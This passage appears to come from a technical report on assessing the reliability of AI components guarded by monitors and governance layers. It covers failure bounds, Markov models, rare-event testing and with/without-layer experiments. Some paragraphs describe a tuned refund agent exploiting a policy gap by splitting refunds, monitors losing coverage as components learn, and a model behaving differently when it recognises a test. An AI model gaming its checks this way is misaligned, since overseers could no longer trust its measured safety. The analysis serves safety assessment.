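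Step 2 can make the assessment overconfident once the system is in use, a problem Popov (2021) examines in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*. Step 2 assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so if A fails once and B handles the demand, it follows that B is perfect and the system can never fail. Popov shows that the predictions stay conservative while testing reveals no failures, but may become too optimistic after failures occur. Learned components fail often, so anyone who applies the bound to a governed system should set *q* from the evidence about the layer's design and not update it automatically from the layer's successes.

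### Beliefs about the two numbers

The derivation treats *p*A and *q* as known, but an assessor only has beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also lower the assessor's confidence in B.

| Developers' understanding | A fails | B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.04 in 100,000 |
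| Poor | 0.18% | 1.8% | 3.24 in 100,000 |
| Average | 0.1% | 1% | 1.64 in 100,000 |

The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average product is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby account for this by including a probability *C* of common-cause failure, in which one cause, such as a misread requirement or a shared sensor, makes both parts fail together. They assume the system is certain to fail if such a cause exists, so the bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *q*. With *C* at 1 in 100,000, the bound in the example rises from 1 to about 2 failures in 100,000 demands.

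That value of *C* reflects a custom among British assessors of refusing to credit any system with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. *C* soon dominates the result. If engineers improved both *p*A and *q* to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be 1 in 100,000. More work on either part would then barely lower the bound, so the effort should go into whatever the two parts share. Littlewood and Rushby accept that their simplification may be inadequate where the target is extremely strict, because *C* combines real common causes with the links between an assessor's beliefs.

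Littlewood and Povyakalo's method does not require an estimate of those links. An assessor multiplies the upper bounds claimed for *p*A and *q*, and adds the probabilities that each bound is wrong. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that *q* is below 1 in 100 can therefore be at least 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10 million.

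The assessor's remaining doubt could include the possibility that the system always fails, so the bound on the chance of failure on the next demand depends on what else the assessor is sure of.

| What the assessor can add | Bound on the chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5% |
| *p*A is certainly below 1 in 1,000 and *q* below 1 in 10 | About 5 in a million |
| The averages of *p*A and *q* are certainly no higher than the two claims | 2 in a million |

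The paper gives a value double the middle figure because of an error in one term. The gap between 5% and a few in a million comes entirely from ruling out the worst cases, so an evaluator who reports a confidence level must also state what could happen in the other 10%.

### Interventions that nobody needed

A second channel that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby analyse these needless interventions alongside missed ones, and extend the analysis to a complex system with a simple monitor, which is the arrangement in most governed systems. Their bound on the risk per hour is

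*c*₁ × (*M*₁ + *f*A × *q*₁) + *c*₂ × (*M*₂ + *f*B × *q*₂).

The first half covers missed violations, each with cost *c*₁. The complex system violates a safety rule *f*A times an hour, and *q*₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching violations. The second half covers needless interventions, each with cost *c*₂. The probability that the monitor is prone to these is *q*₂, and if it is, it intervenes needlessly *f*B times an hour. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the rates at which shared parts, such as sensors, cause missed violations and needless interventions, respectively.

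Suppose the complex system violates a rule once in 1,000 hours and *q*₁ is 1 in 1,000. Apart from shared causes, the governed system then misses at most one violation in a million hours. This rate is low partly because violations are rare, but their rarity doesn't reduce needless interventions, since a flawed monitor can misfire at any time. If a flawed monitor misfired every hour, *q*₂ would have to be 1 in a million to limit needless interventions to one in a million hours. If tests could show that even a flawed monitor would misfire only once in 1,000 hours, a *q*₂ of 1 in 1,000 would be enough.

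A needless intervention nearly caused a disaster on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The Airbus A300 had stalled repeatedly and was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate that a monitor was programmed to treat as a sign of a failed data connection. The monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, so even a perfectly reliable one would have blanked the displays.

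On another Airbus, an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, a safeguard apparently meant to prevent false alarms blocked a real warning. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but another computer discarded its warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them appeared to be working but could not send its commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and would seldom raise a false alarm.

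They conclude that the choice of property to monitor can matter more than whether the monitor is perfect. They would treat the match between the property and the real danger as a matter of reliability, with its own failure rate, because how well a property fits the danger can vary from one demand to the next.

### Learned monitors and tuned components

Littlewood and Rushby's argument suits the refund limit well because the limit is one comparison, and engineers can plausibly claim that it never permits a single refund of $500 or more. The argument does not suit a layer that contains a learned monitor, because such a monitor will make some errors. *q* is then practically 1, and the bound is just the component's own failure rate. The monitor may still prevent most failures, but this argument cannot show that it does. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024)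 describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the component and predicts the safety risk of its output. Because the two share inputs, an image that causes an error in the component is also more likely to cause one in the monitor.

Littlewood and Povyakalo state that none of their results apply when both channels are too complex for a claim of perfection. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* covers that case by having the assessor state a probability that the two parts' failures are "not worse than independent". In a simple version, a component errs on 1% of demands, a monitor fails on 2%, and the assessor is 90% sure that multiplying the two rates is safe. The bound on joint failure is then 90% of 0.02% plus 10% of 1%, or about 0.12%. Most of that comes from the 10% doubt, so the assessor mainly needs evidence about joint failures.

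The argument can fail even for a simple layer if developers train or tune the component against that layer. Step 3 assumes that the component's failure rate is independent of whether the layer is flawed. For example, a refund agent might earn a reward in training whenever a refund goes through. If the policy engine has a gap, such as permitting two refunds of $450 on one $900 order, training will favour using it. An agent trained against an engine without the gap would not learn to do this, so the agent's failure rate depends on whether the layer is flawed.

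Suppose the layer has a 1 in 100 chance of a gap, and the tuned agent attempts a bad refund on 5% of demands if there is a gap and about 0.05% if there isn't. Its average failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000, and multiplying that by the layer's 1 in 100 still gives 1 in 100,000. The true bound is 5% × 1%, or 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times as high. Developers can reduce this problem by measuring the agent's failures again after the last round of tuning and counting every bad proposal, including those the layer permits. A measured rate of 5% would reveal the problem, provided the testers recognise a split refund as a failure.

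Ordinary training of a component can also make its monitor less effective. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, saved five versions of a neural-network driver at successive stages of its training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios in a simulated town. They then replayed the runs with a fixed, non-learned monitor that used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. The monitor's coverage is the share of the driver's crashes that it prevented.

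| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic: crashes per km without monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Normal traffic: coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Normal traffic: crashes per km with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles: crashes per km without monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice the vehicles: coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Twice the vehicles: crashes per km with monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

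With twice the vehicles, the fifth version of the driver crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The driver had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, and the remaining crashes were harder to prevent. An evaluator who assumed that the monitor's coverage would stay as measured on the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

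These drivers crashed every few kilometres, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a mature car. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and leave open whether training on the monitor's alerts would make it worse. Still, the result is enough to rule out measuring the monitor once and retesting only the component after each update.

### A chain for the component, the monitor and the fallback

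The formulas so far treat each demand separately and leave out the order of events, such as a monitor failing weeks before anyone needs it. A Markov chain can represent that order. It consists of a set of states and the rates at which the system moves between them, and the next move depends only on the current state.

In a hypothetical delivery robot, the component fails once in 1,000 hours on average and the monitor silently stops working once in 10,000 hours. When the monitor detects a failure, the fallback stops the robot safely 95% of the time.

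| From | Event | Rate per hour | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Component fails, fallback succeeds | 0.00095 | Safe stop |
| Working | Component fails, fallback fails | 0.00005 | Harm |
| Working | Monitor stops working | 0.0001 | Unmonitored |
| Unmonitored | Component fails | 0.001 | Harm |

Ten of every 11 departures from "Working" are component failures, which cause harm 5% of the time. The other is a monitor failure, which always leads to harm later. The robot's run therefore has a 10/11 × 5% + 1/11, or 13.6%, chance of ending in harm. Two-thirds of this comes from monitor failures, even though they are a tenth as frequent as component failures.

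Small changes to the chain show what would help.

| Version | Runs that end in harm |
|---|---|
| No one checks the monitor | 13.6% |
| Staff find and repair a dead monitor within 24 hours on average | 5.2% |
| As above, but one component failure in ten also disables the monitor | 14.7% |

Routine checks remove nearly all the harm from failed monitors, but a modest share of common-cause failures more than cancels that gain. A better fallback can't make up for the loss. Raising the fallback's success rate to 99% would cut the 5.2% to 1.2%, but it would cut the 14.7%, which includes common-cause failures, only to 11.1%.

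Probabilistic model checking automates such calculations. The engineer specifies the chain and a property to check, such as "the chance of harm within 1,000 hours is at most 5%". The tool then calculates the probability by solving equations over all the states. For the version without checks, the probability is 5.6%, so the property fails. Unlike simulation, this method does not depend on random samples, which might miss a rare path. Some tools also allow choices without assigned probabilities, such as which action an agent will propose, and calculate the worst result over all of them. This suits learned components, whose choices are hard to predict, though the worst case may be much worse than anything the agent would cause.

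Twenty parts that can each be working or failed already give the chain about a million states, too many to write by hand. A stochastic activity network is a more compact description from which a tool can generate the chain. In its diagram, tokens represent working parts. Timed activities, such as failures, remove or move the tokens at given rates. Gates contain the rules for what happens next, such as "if both selectors have failed, begin an emergency stop".

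### Four designs for a self-driving car

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) uses stochastic activity networks to compare four designs for a Level 4 car that drives itself on motorways. At Level 4, no person has to supervise the car within its operational domain.

- **Three-way voting** has three different driving systems and two voters that look for a majority.
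- **Channel-wise checking** has a main driving system, a fallback driving system, and one monitor that checks both.
- **Layer-wise checking** also has a main and a fallback system, but each has its own monitor.
- **AD-EYE** has a main system, a monitor that sets limits on what the main system may do, and a fallback that nothing checks.

Every design also has a duplicated simple unit that passes the chosen commands to the car. If the design can't settle on a command, the car carries out a stored emergency stop.

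Drago and colleagues gave every complex part a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours and every simple part 1 in a million. In the baseline, 87.5% of complex-part failures are independent and the rest come from common causes that affect two or more parts at once. A failed complex part behaves erratically 30% of the time and otherwise goes silent. The emergency stop works 85% of the time. The three voting systems can disagree when nothing is broken, and the team tried rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million hours for these disagreements.

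The paper plots its results as curves. Safety here is the chance that the car has not reached an unsafe state, and reliability is the chance that it is still driving.

| Design | Safety over 35,000 hours | Reliability | Chance that the run finally ends safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise checking | Highest | Below voting with rare or medium disagreement | Similar to voting with rare disagreement |
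| Channel-wise checking | Second, and steady | Second lowest | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Below channel-wise checking | Middle | Highest |
| Voting, rare disagreement | High at first, later below channel-wise checking | Among the highest | Lower than with frequent disagreement |
| Voting, frequent disagreement | Lowest | Lowest | Higher than with rare disagreement |

Layer-wise checking looks safest over 35,000 hours, but AD-EYE is the most likely to end in a safe stop. The layer-wise car keeps driving after some failures, so its run lasts longer but more failures can accumulate. Channel-wise checking stops the car after any single failure. A buyer who wants few interruptions would therefore choose a different design from one who wants the safest final outcome.

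A governance layer can cause harm by intervening when disagreements are frequent. If a disagreement occurs once in 10,000 hours and the emergency stop it triggers has a 15% chance of failing, disagreements alone would put the car in an unsafe state about once in 67,000 hours. A single complex part fails less often, once in 100,000 hours.

The models cover 35,000 hours, or four years of non-stop driving, with no repairs. A given complex part has a 5% chance of having failed after 5,000 hours and a 30% chance by the end. A real operator would service the car long before then, so the early part of the curves matters more than the final outcomes.

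### Where the input probabilities come from

Drago and colleagues based the failure rates in the driving study on preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with an industry working group, rather than on measurements. They gave all four designs the same rates because they had no reliable data to justify different ones. They did not compare the results with real vehicles, and they present the rankings as relative.

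Changing the emergency stop's success rate from 75% to 95% had no effect on how long the cars kept driving, but it strongly affected how often channel-wise checking and AD-EYE ended safely, because those two rely most on the emergency stop. Raising the share of erratic failures from 10% to 50% led to more unsafe endings for layer-wise checking and, to a lesser extent, for voting.

The same change lengthened AD-EYE's average time to failure, partly because nothing checks AD-EYE's fallback. If the fallback fails erratically, the failure goes undetected, the car continues to operate, and the model counts those hours as normal operation. An average time to failure can therefore rise because failures have become harder to detect.

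The result for common-cause failures is the most surprising. The study varied the share of failures that were independent from 80% (85% in one passage) to 95%, and the balance between safe and unsafe endings hardly changed. The cars even lasted longer when common causes were more frequent, because in the models one common-cause event replaces several separate failures. With three complex parts, an independent share of 80% produces 2.6 failure events per 100,000 hours, and a share of 95% produces 2.9.

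Common causes still matter. In these models, a common cause makes several parts fail at once, but whether each part then behaves erratically or goes silent is drawn at random, independently of the others. A shared flaw in training data could be worse, since it might make the driving system choose a dangerous path and the monitor approve it. In the robot example, where a common-cause failure always led to harm, a common-cause share of 10% nearly tripled the harm. Changing the numbers in a model cannot reveal that it misrepresents the effects of a common cause, because the error is in how the model defines its events.

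Constant failure rates are also a poor fit for learned components. The driving models describe parts that work until they break and then stay broken. A neural network can misread a scene in low sun without anything having broken, then recover a second later.

*Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023) addresses this by adding a model of the surroundings, which describes how conditions such as brightness change over time and how the network's errors depend on them. The method predicts reliability for different safeguards before anyone builds the system. In two case studies with existing simulators, its results matched the simulators'. It needs more inputs than a constant rate does, including how often each condition occurs and how often the network errs in it, and engineers have to get those from field data and tests.

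## Statistical testing and simulation of rare failures

Evaluators can test a governed system on demands like those it will meet in use and count the failures. Every test exercises the learned component, the governance layer and the fallback at once, so evaluators don't need a proof about the neural network or an estimate of how often two parts fail together. The difficulty is that the number of tests needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure probability they want to rule out.

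### What a run without failures shows

Suppose demands are drawn independently at random from the operational profile, and the system fails on each with probability *p*. The chance that it handles *n* demands in a row without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, evaluators need a failure-free run long enough that a system with failure probability *p* would complete it at most 5% of the time. Solving e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the run must contain about 3/*p* demands.

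| Claimed failure probability | Demands without failure, 95% confidence | Demands without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the first two figures for 99% confidence and mentions a test about as large as the second figure for the software that can shut down the Sizewell B reactor. A shop that receives 200 refund requests a day would need 30,000 requests, or 150 days, without an error to claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. One error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 requests.

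The 95% is the probability that a system that fails once in 10,000 demands would fail the test. It is not the probability that this system is good enough, which also depends on what evaluators had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation also assumes that evaluators notice every failure. If a language model checks the refunds and misses half of the wrong ones at random, supporting the same claim takes 60,000 requests. If it always misses one kind of error, such as split refunds, testing more requests won't reveal those errors.

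It is also easy to run tests whose results aren't independent. Running 300 customer stories 100 times each produces 30,000 results but reveals little about a 301st story. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify when unsure that a classifier's successive results are independent. As results without failures accumulated, this confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero, because a very long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

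### One failure in a billion hours

Testing whether a system meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA with a target ten times as strict, at most a 1 in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail once in 10 billion hours on average. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Reliably distinguishing systems that meet the target from those that don't would take even longer.

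One way to shorten testing is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the reliability target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the projected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

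Littlewood explains that debugging improves reliability more slowly over time because frequent bugs show up first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them helps less. In IBM data that he cites, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear once in 5,000 years of use. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier trend contains no information about the latest fix.

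The other shortcut, testing faster than real time, works for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's target takes only 1.3 years of testing. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, which leaves little waiting time to skip.

Software agents fall between these cases, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. The limit is mostly cost. At 50 cents a run, including the judge, testing a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 costs $15,000, and testing a claimed rate of 1 in 100 million costs $150 million.

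Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using a Bayesian argument, which Littlewood summarises. If the assessor initially favours no failure rate over any other, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving a further *t* hours. It therefore has only a 50:50 chance of running for another *t*₀ hours, and a 99% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours requires 99,000 hours without failure first. Littlewood stresses that this limits what engineers can demonstrate before release, and that some systems, such as the airliners that were recent at the time, later turned out to be as safe as their makers had claimed.

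### 275 million miles

The best-known application to cars comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In 2013, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars must cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

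Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on the claim. They therefore argue that test-driving cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that, as a result, nobody may be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road. Commercial fleets can accumulate such mileages, but only after someone has decided to release them.

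These results concern road testing on its own, and the main replies to them bring in other evidence or make each test more informative.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

Before a road test, an assessor has usually reviewed the design and seen simulation results. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it requires a prior, which is a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Few assessors could justify every detail of this distribution, and those details can determine the conclusion when the data contain few or no failures.

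Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and gives the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them would produce. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to RAND's question. The assessor in the paper is 90% sure that a car meets its engineering goal, a fatality rate one-hundredth that of human drivers, and wants to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

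The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the engineering goal and the other 10% just above the human rate, where a car would be unacceptable but hard to detect by testing. The odds that the car is acceptable are 9 to 1 before the test and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test has to multiply them by 2.1. Driving *n* miles without a fatality multiplies the odds by about e^(*n* × 1.08 × 10⁻⁸), where the constant is the human rate minus the goal. Multiplying the odds by 2.1 takes 69 million miles without a fatality, a quarter of RAND's figure.

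| Belief beforehand that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The first and last rows come from Zhao and colleagues, and the middle row follows from the same formula. An assessor who gave the car even odds of being 100 times safer than human drivers would therefore require about RAND's 275 million miles.

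The obvious criticism is that the result depends mostly on the 90% belief, which no road test could have established. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety monitors that are simple enough for conventional verification, and on how many similarly verified systems later proved free of safety faults. That evidence is reasonable, but a monitor that correctly enforces a braking rule supports the belief only to the extent that the rule covers the ways people die in crashes. If the assessor's beliefs don't cover rates below the engineering goal, no amount of driving will support a claim of a rate lower than that goal.

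The saving also disappears once fatalities occur. In an example with 43 deaths, an assessor with the same 90% belief would need 79 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% below the human rate. An assessor using a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely would need 6.4 billion.

An assessment is conservative only for the question asked and the data used. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, may be far from the worst for another, such as the expected failure rate. Salako and Muhammad found a similar problem when a log records failures without their type. Their example is a car's safety monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct classifications and then fails once. An assessor who ignores the type of failure needs about 10 billion further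 successes to return to 95% confidence, while one who takes it into account needs about 10 trillion.

The difference arises because a good monitor might hardly ever make one kind of error. If an assessor believes this, a single error of that kind is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor also thinks good monitors might never make that error, no number of later successes restores the lost confidence. Evaluators of a governance layer should therefore log missed violations and needless interventions separately from the start.

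### Testing around each example

Another reply is to learn more from each labelled example by also testing inputs close to it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate a classifier's error rate in four steps:

1. Divide the space of inputs into cells small enough for every input in a cell to have the same correct label. The distance between the closest examples with different labels determines the size.
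2. Estimate from operational data how often an input falls in each cell.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and record the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency, add the results, and carry the uncertainty of both estimates into an upper limit.

The last step applies the weighted sum that defines the probability of failure on demand to thousands of small regions. Dong and colleagues first demonstrated it on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' error rates was 0.30%, but the weighted estimate was 0.49%, because errors clustered near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also common.

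The classifier's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness to small changes. But their method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If the test points also follow it, 1.8% is a direct estimate of the same quantity, and the method's upper limit of 0.49% is much too low.

Cells without data are a likely cause, because the method labels them by a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions. A cell that the classifier always gets wrong therefore counts as free of errors. The upper limit accounts for sampling noise but not for this kind of mistake.

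The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Each of its images contains nearly 200,000 numbers, too many to divide into cells, so Dong and colleagues trained a second network to compress each image to eight numbers. They estimated the frequencies in that smaller space and tested a random selection of cells around existing images. Training the vehicle's detector on deliberately perturbed images lowered its estimated error rate. On a physical ground robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss that could outweigh the benefit.

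For images, the estimate also assumes that inputs within a cell are equally likely, and it ignores errors in the estimated frequencies. It covers only images close to those already collected, so an object or lighting condition missing from the collection has no effect on the result. Dong and colleagues list the frequencies and the correct labels among the open problems.

### Making rare failures common

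Simulation lets engineers choose which situations to test. With importance sampling, they simulate dangerous situations more often than these occur in use, then correct the result for the difference.

Suppose low sun shines into a car's camera in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. The car fails in 10% of those encounters and never in the others, so its true failure probability is 1 in 10,000. If engineers simulated 10,000 encounters with low sun as common as in real driving, they would expect one failure, with a 37% chance of seeing none. If they instead put low sun in half of the encounters, they would see about 500 failures. Low sun is then 500 times as common as in real driving, so they count each failure as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is 500 ÷ 500 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4%. Simulating low sun at its real frequency would take about 5 million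 encounters to reach the same precision.

The estimate can be far too low if the engineers overlook a kind of failure. Suppose the car also fails whenever a mirrored lorry stands behind the pedestrian, which happens in 1 of every 5,000 encounters without low sun. The true failure probability is then 3 in 10,000. Only 5,000 of the simulated encounters lack low sun, so there is a 37% chance that none contains the lorry. The engineers would then still report a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a third of the true value, with an error of 4%. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that existing black-box methods can produce dangerous underestimates of this kind that the usual diagnostics miss.

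Splitting is a related method that simulates a rare event in stages to estimate its probability. Suppose one simulated run in ten brings the car within 10 metres of a pedestrian, one in ten of those comes within 5 metres, one in ten of those comes within 2 metres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. Engineers copy the runs that reach each distance and continue the copies from that point. With 1,000 runs per stage, about 100 reach the next distance or, in the last stage, collide. Engineers multiply the four fractions to estimate a collision probability of 1 in 10,000. If they used 4,000 ordinary runs instead, they would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no collision.

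Adaptive stress testing aims instead to find likely failures. A search algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as pedestrian movements and sensor noise. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances that led to it were likely. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) presents this as a practical way to find failures without simplifying the scenarios.

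Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but doesn't estimate the failure rate. If it finds a crash whose exact sequence of disturbances has a probability of 1 in 100 million, the chance of a crash is at least that high. If 10,000 equally likely sequences also cause crashes, the chance is at least 1 in 10,000, but the search doesn't count them. A search that finds no failures also proves little, because it may have missed them. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) accordingly lists adaptive stress testing among methods for choosing test cases. Engineers can use the failures it finds to decide which situations importance sampling should simulate more often.

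### From the simulator to the road

Importance sampling and splitting estimate how often the system fails in the simulator. Suppose the simulator misrepresents a share *u* of real situations, and engineers don't know how the system behaves in those. The real failure probability could then be as high as *u* plus the simulated one. If *u* is 1 in 1,000 and the simulated probability is 1 in a million, engineers can claim only that the real probability is at most about 1 in 1,000, and more simulated runs won't lower that bound.

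The rule for failure-free testing also applies to the simulator. To show with 95% confidence that *u* is below 1 in 1,000, engineers would have to compare 3,000 randomly chosen real situations with their simulated versions and find an adequate match every time. Very large simulated mileages are therefore hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million on roads. The simulated total is 36 times RAND's 275 million, but engineers could use it to answer RAND's question only if the simulated miles resembled real ones in everything that affects fatal crashes.

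Simulation is particularly weak for cameras, since a network may respond differently to rendered images than to real ones. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses a perception error model, a statistical description of the errors a network makes on real sensor data. It then uses importance sampling to make the most damaging errors more frequent in the simulation. With this method, engineers no longer need realistic images, but they need enough real data to know how the errors depend on the situation.

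Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence if engineers can justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios and check it with at least some physical tests. For language-model agents, engineers usually simulate the customers and tools. When Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour from simulated deployments, differences in how tools behaved caused most of the largest errors. If a model recognises the simulation, its failure-free runs may also show only how it behaves when tested.

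### How a governance layer changes the count

A governance layer can greatly reduce the reliability that engineers must demonstrate for the learned component. Suppose a shop wants at most one wrong payment in a million requests. Testing the governed system directly would take 3 million requests without a failure. If the layer is simple and evidence about its design supports at most a 1 in 100 chance of a design flaw, the two-channel bound lets the shop test the component to 1 in 10,000 instead, which takes 30,000 requests without a failure.

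That reduction in testing is not available for a learned monitor, which certainly makes some errors. Suppose a component fails on 1% of demands, and engineers want to show that the component and its monitor fail together on fewer than 1 in 10,000. They could do this by showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the component's failures, which requires testing it on about 300 failures and finding that it catches them all. But collecting 300 failures takes about 30,000 demands, as many as testing the whole system. Importance sampling can supply the failures faster if engineers know how often each kind occurs in use.

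After any change to the model, the policies or the tools, evaluators must decide whether to restart the count of successes. Littlewood's conservative answer is to treat software as a new program after every fix and count only the successes since then. Under this rule, a shop that needs 150 days of real requests and receives a new model every two months would never finish. It could replay old requests through the new model in a few hours, but a customer's recorded replies may no longer fit what the new agent writes.

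Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence from an old version of a car an assessor can reuse for a new version. They assume that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which is enough to support the claim in their earlier example, and that the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
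|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The assessor was 90% sure that the old version met its engineering goal, but has only this weaker belief about the new one. An assessor who could justify the same 90% for the new version independently would do better to assess it from scratch.

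Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a car that stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% sure for each season that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They report that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones. Their stated conditions give a figure closer to 160, and lower confidence levels than the paper reports. With either figure, most of the winter evidence loses its value. They leave software updates to future work.

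A stable governance layer could provide some of the confidence that a new version is no worse than the last. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if simple safety subsystems prevent most accidents, the car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while its learned parts change. They call this a first approximation, since an update also changes which failures the subsystems must catch. The simulated driver that Terrosi and colleagues trained is a counterexample. Its later version crashed more often in dense traffic with the same monitor in place.

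Changes to a policy can be easier to justify. If a shop lowers its refund limit from $500 to $400, engineers can prove that the new policy denies every individual refund the old one would have denied. The old record of wrong payments then still gives an upper limit on wrong payments under the new policy, as long as the agent proposes the same refunds as before. If the agent responds to the new denials by splitting refunds, the shop would have to check its proposals again, even though the agent's model had not changed.

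## Experiments with and without a governance layer

Testing a governed system as a whole estimates how often it fails, but not how much the governance layer affects that rate. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands might do just as well without the layer. To measure the layer's effect, evaluators can run the system with the layer on and with it off, then compare the results.

### The on/off design

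In the ideal experiment, both arms use the same learned component, tasks and conditions, and only the layer and its fallback differ. Evaluators run each task several times and report the harm prevented alongside the work lost.

Experiments also need to count both the forbidden and the permitted actions that go through in each run. Suppose an agent attempts 100 database changes, 20 of them forbidden, and a layer blocks 19 of the forbidden changes and 60 of the permitted ones. The forbidden share of the changes that go through falls from 20% to about 5%, but the layer has also blocked three-quarters of the permitted changes.

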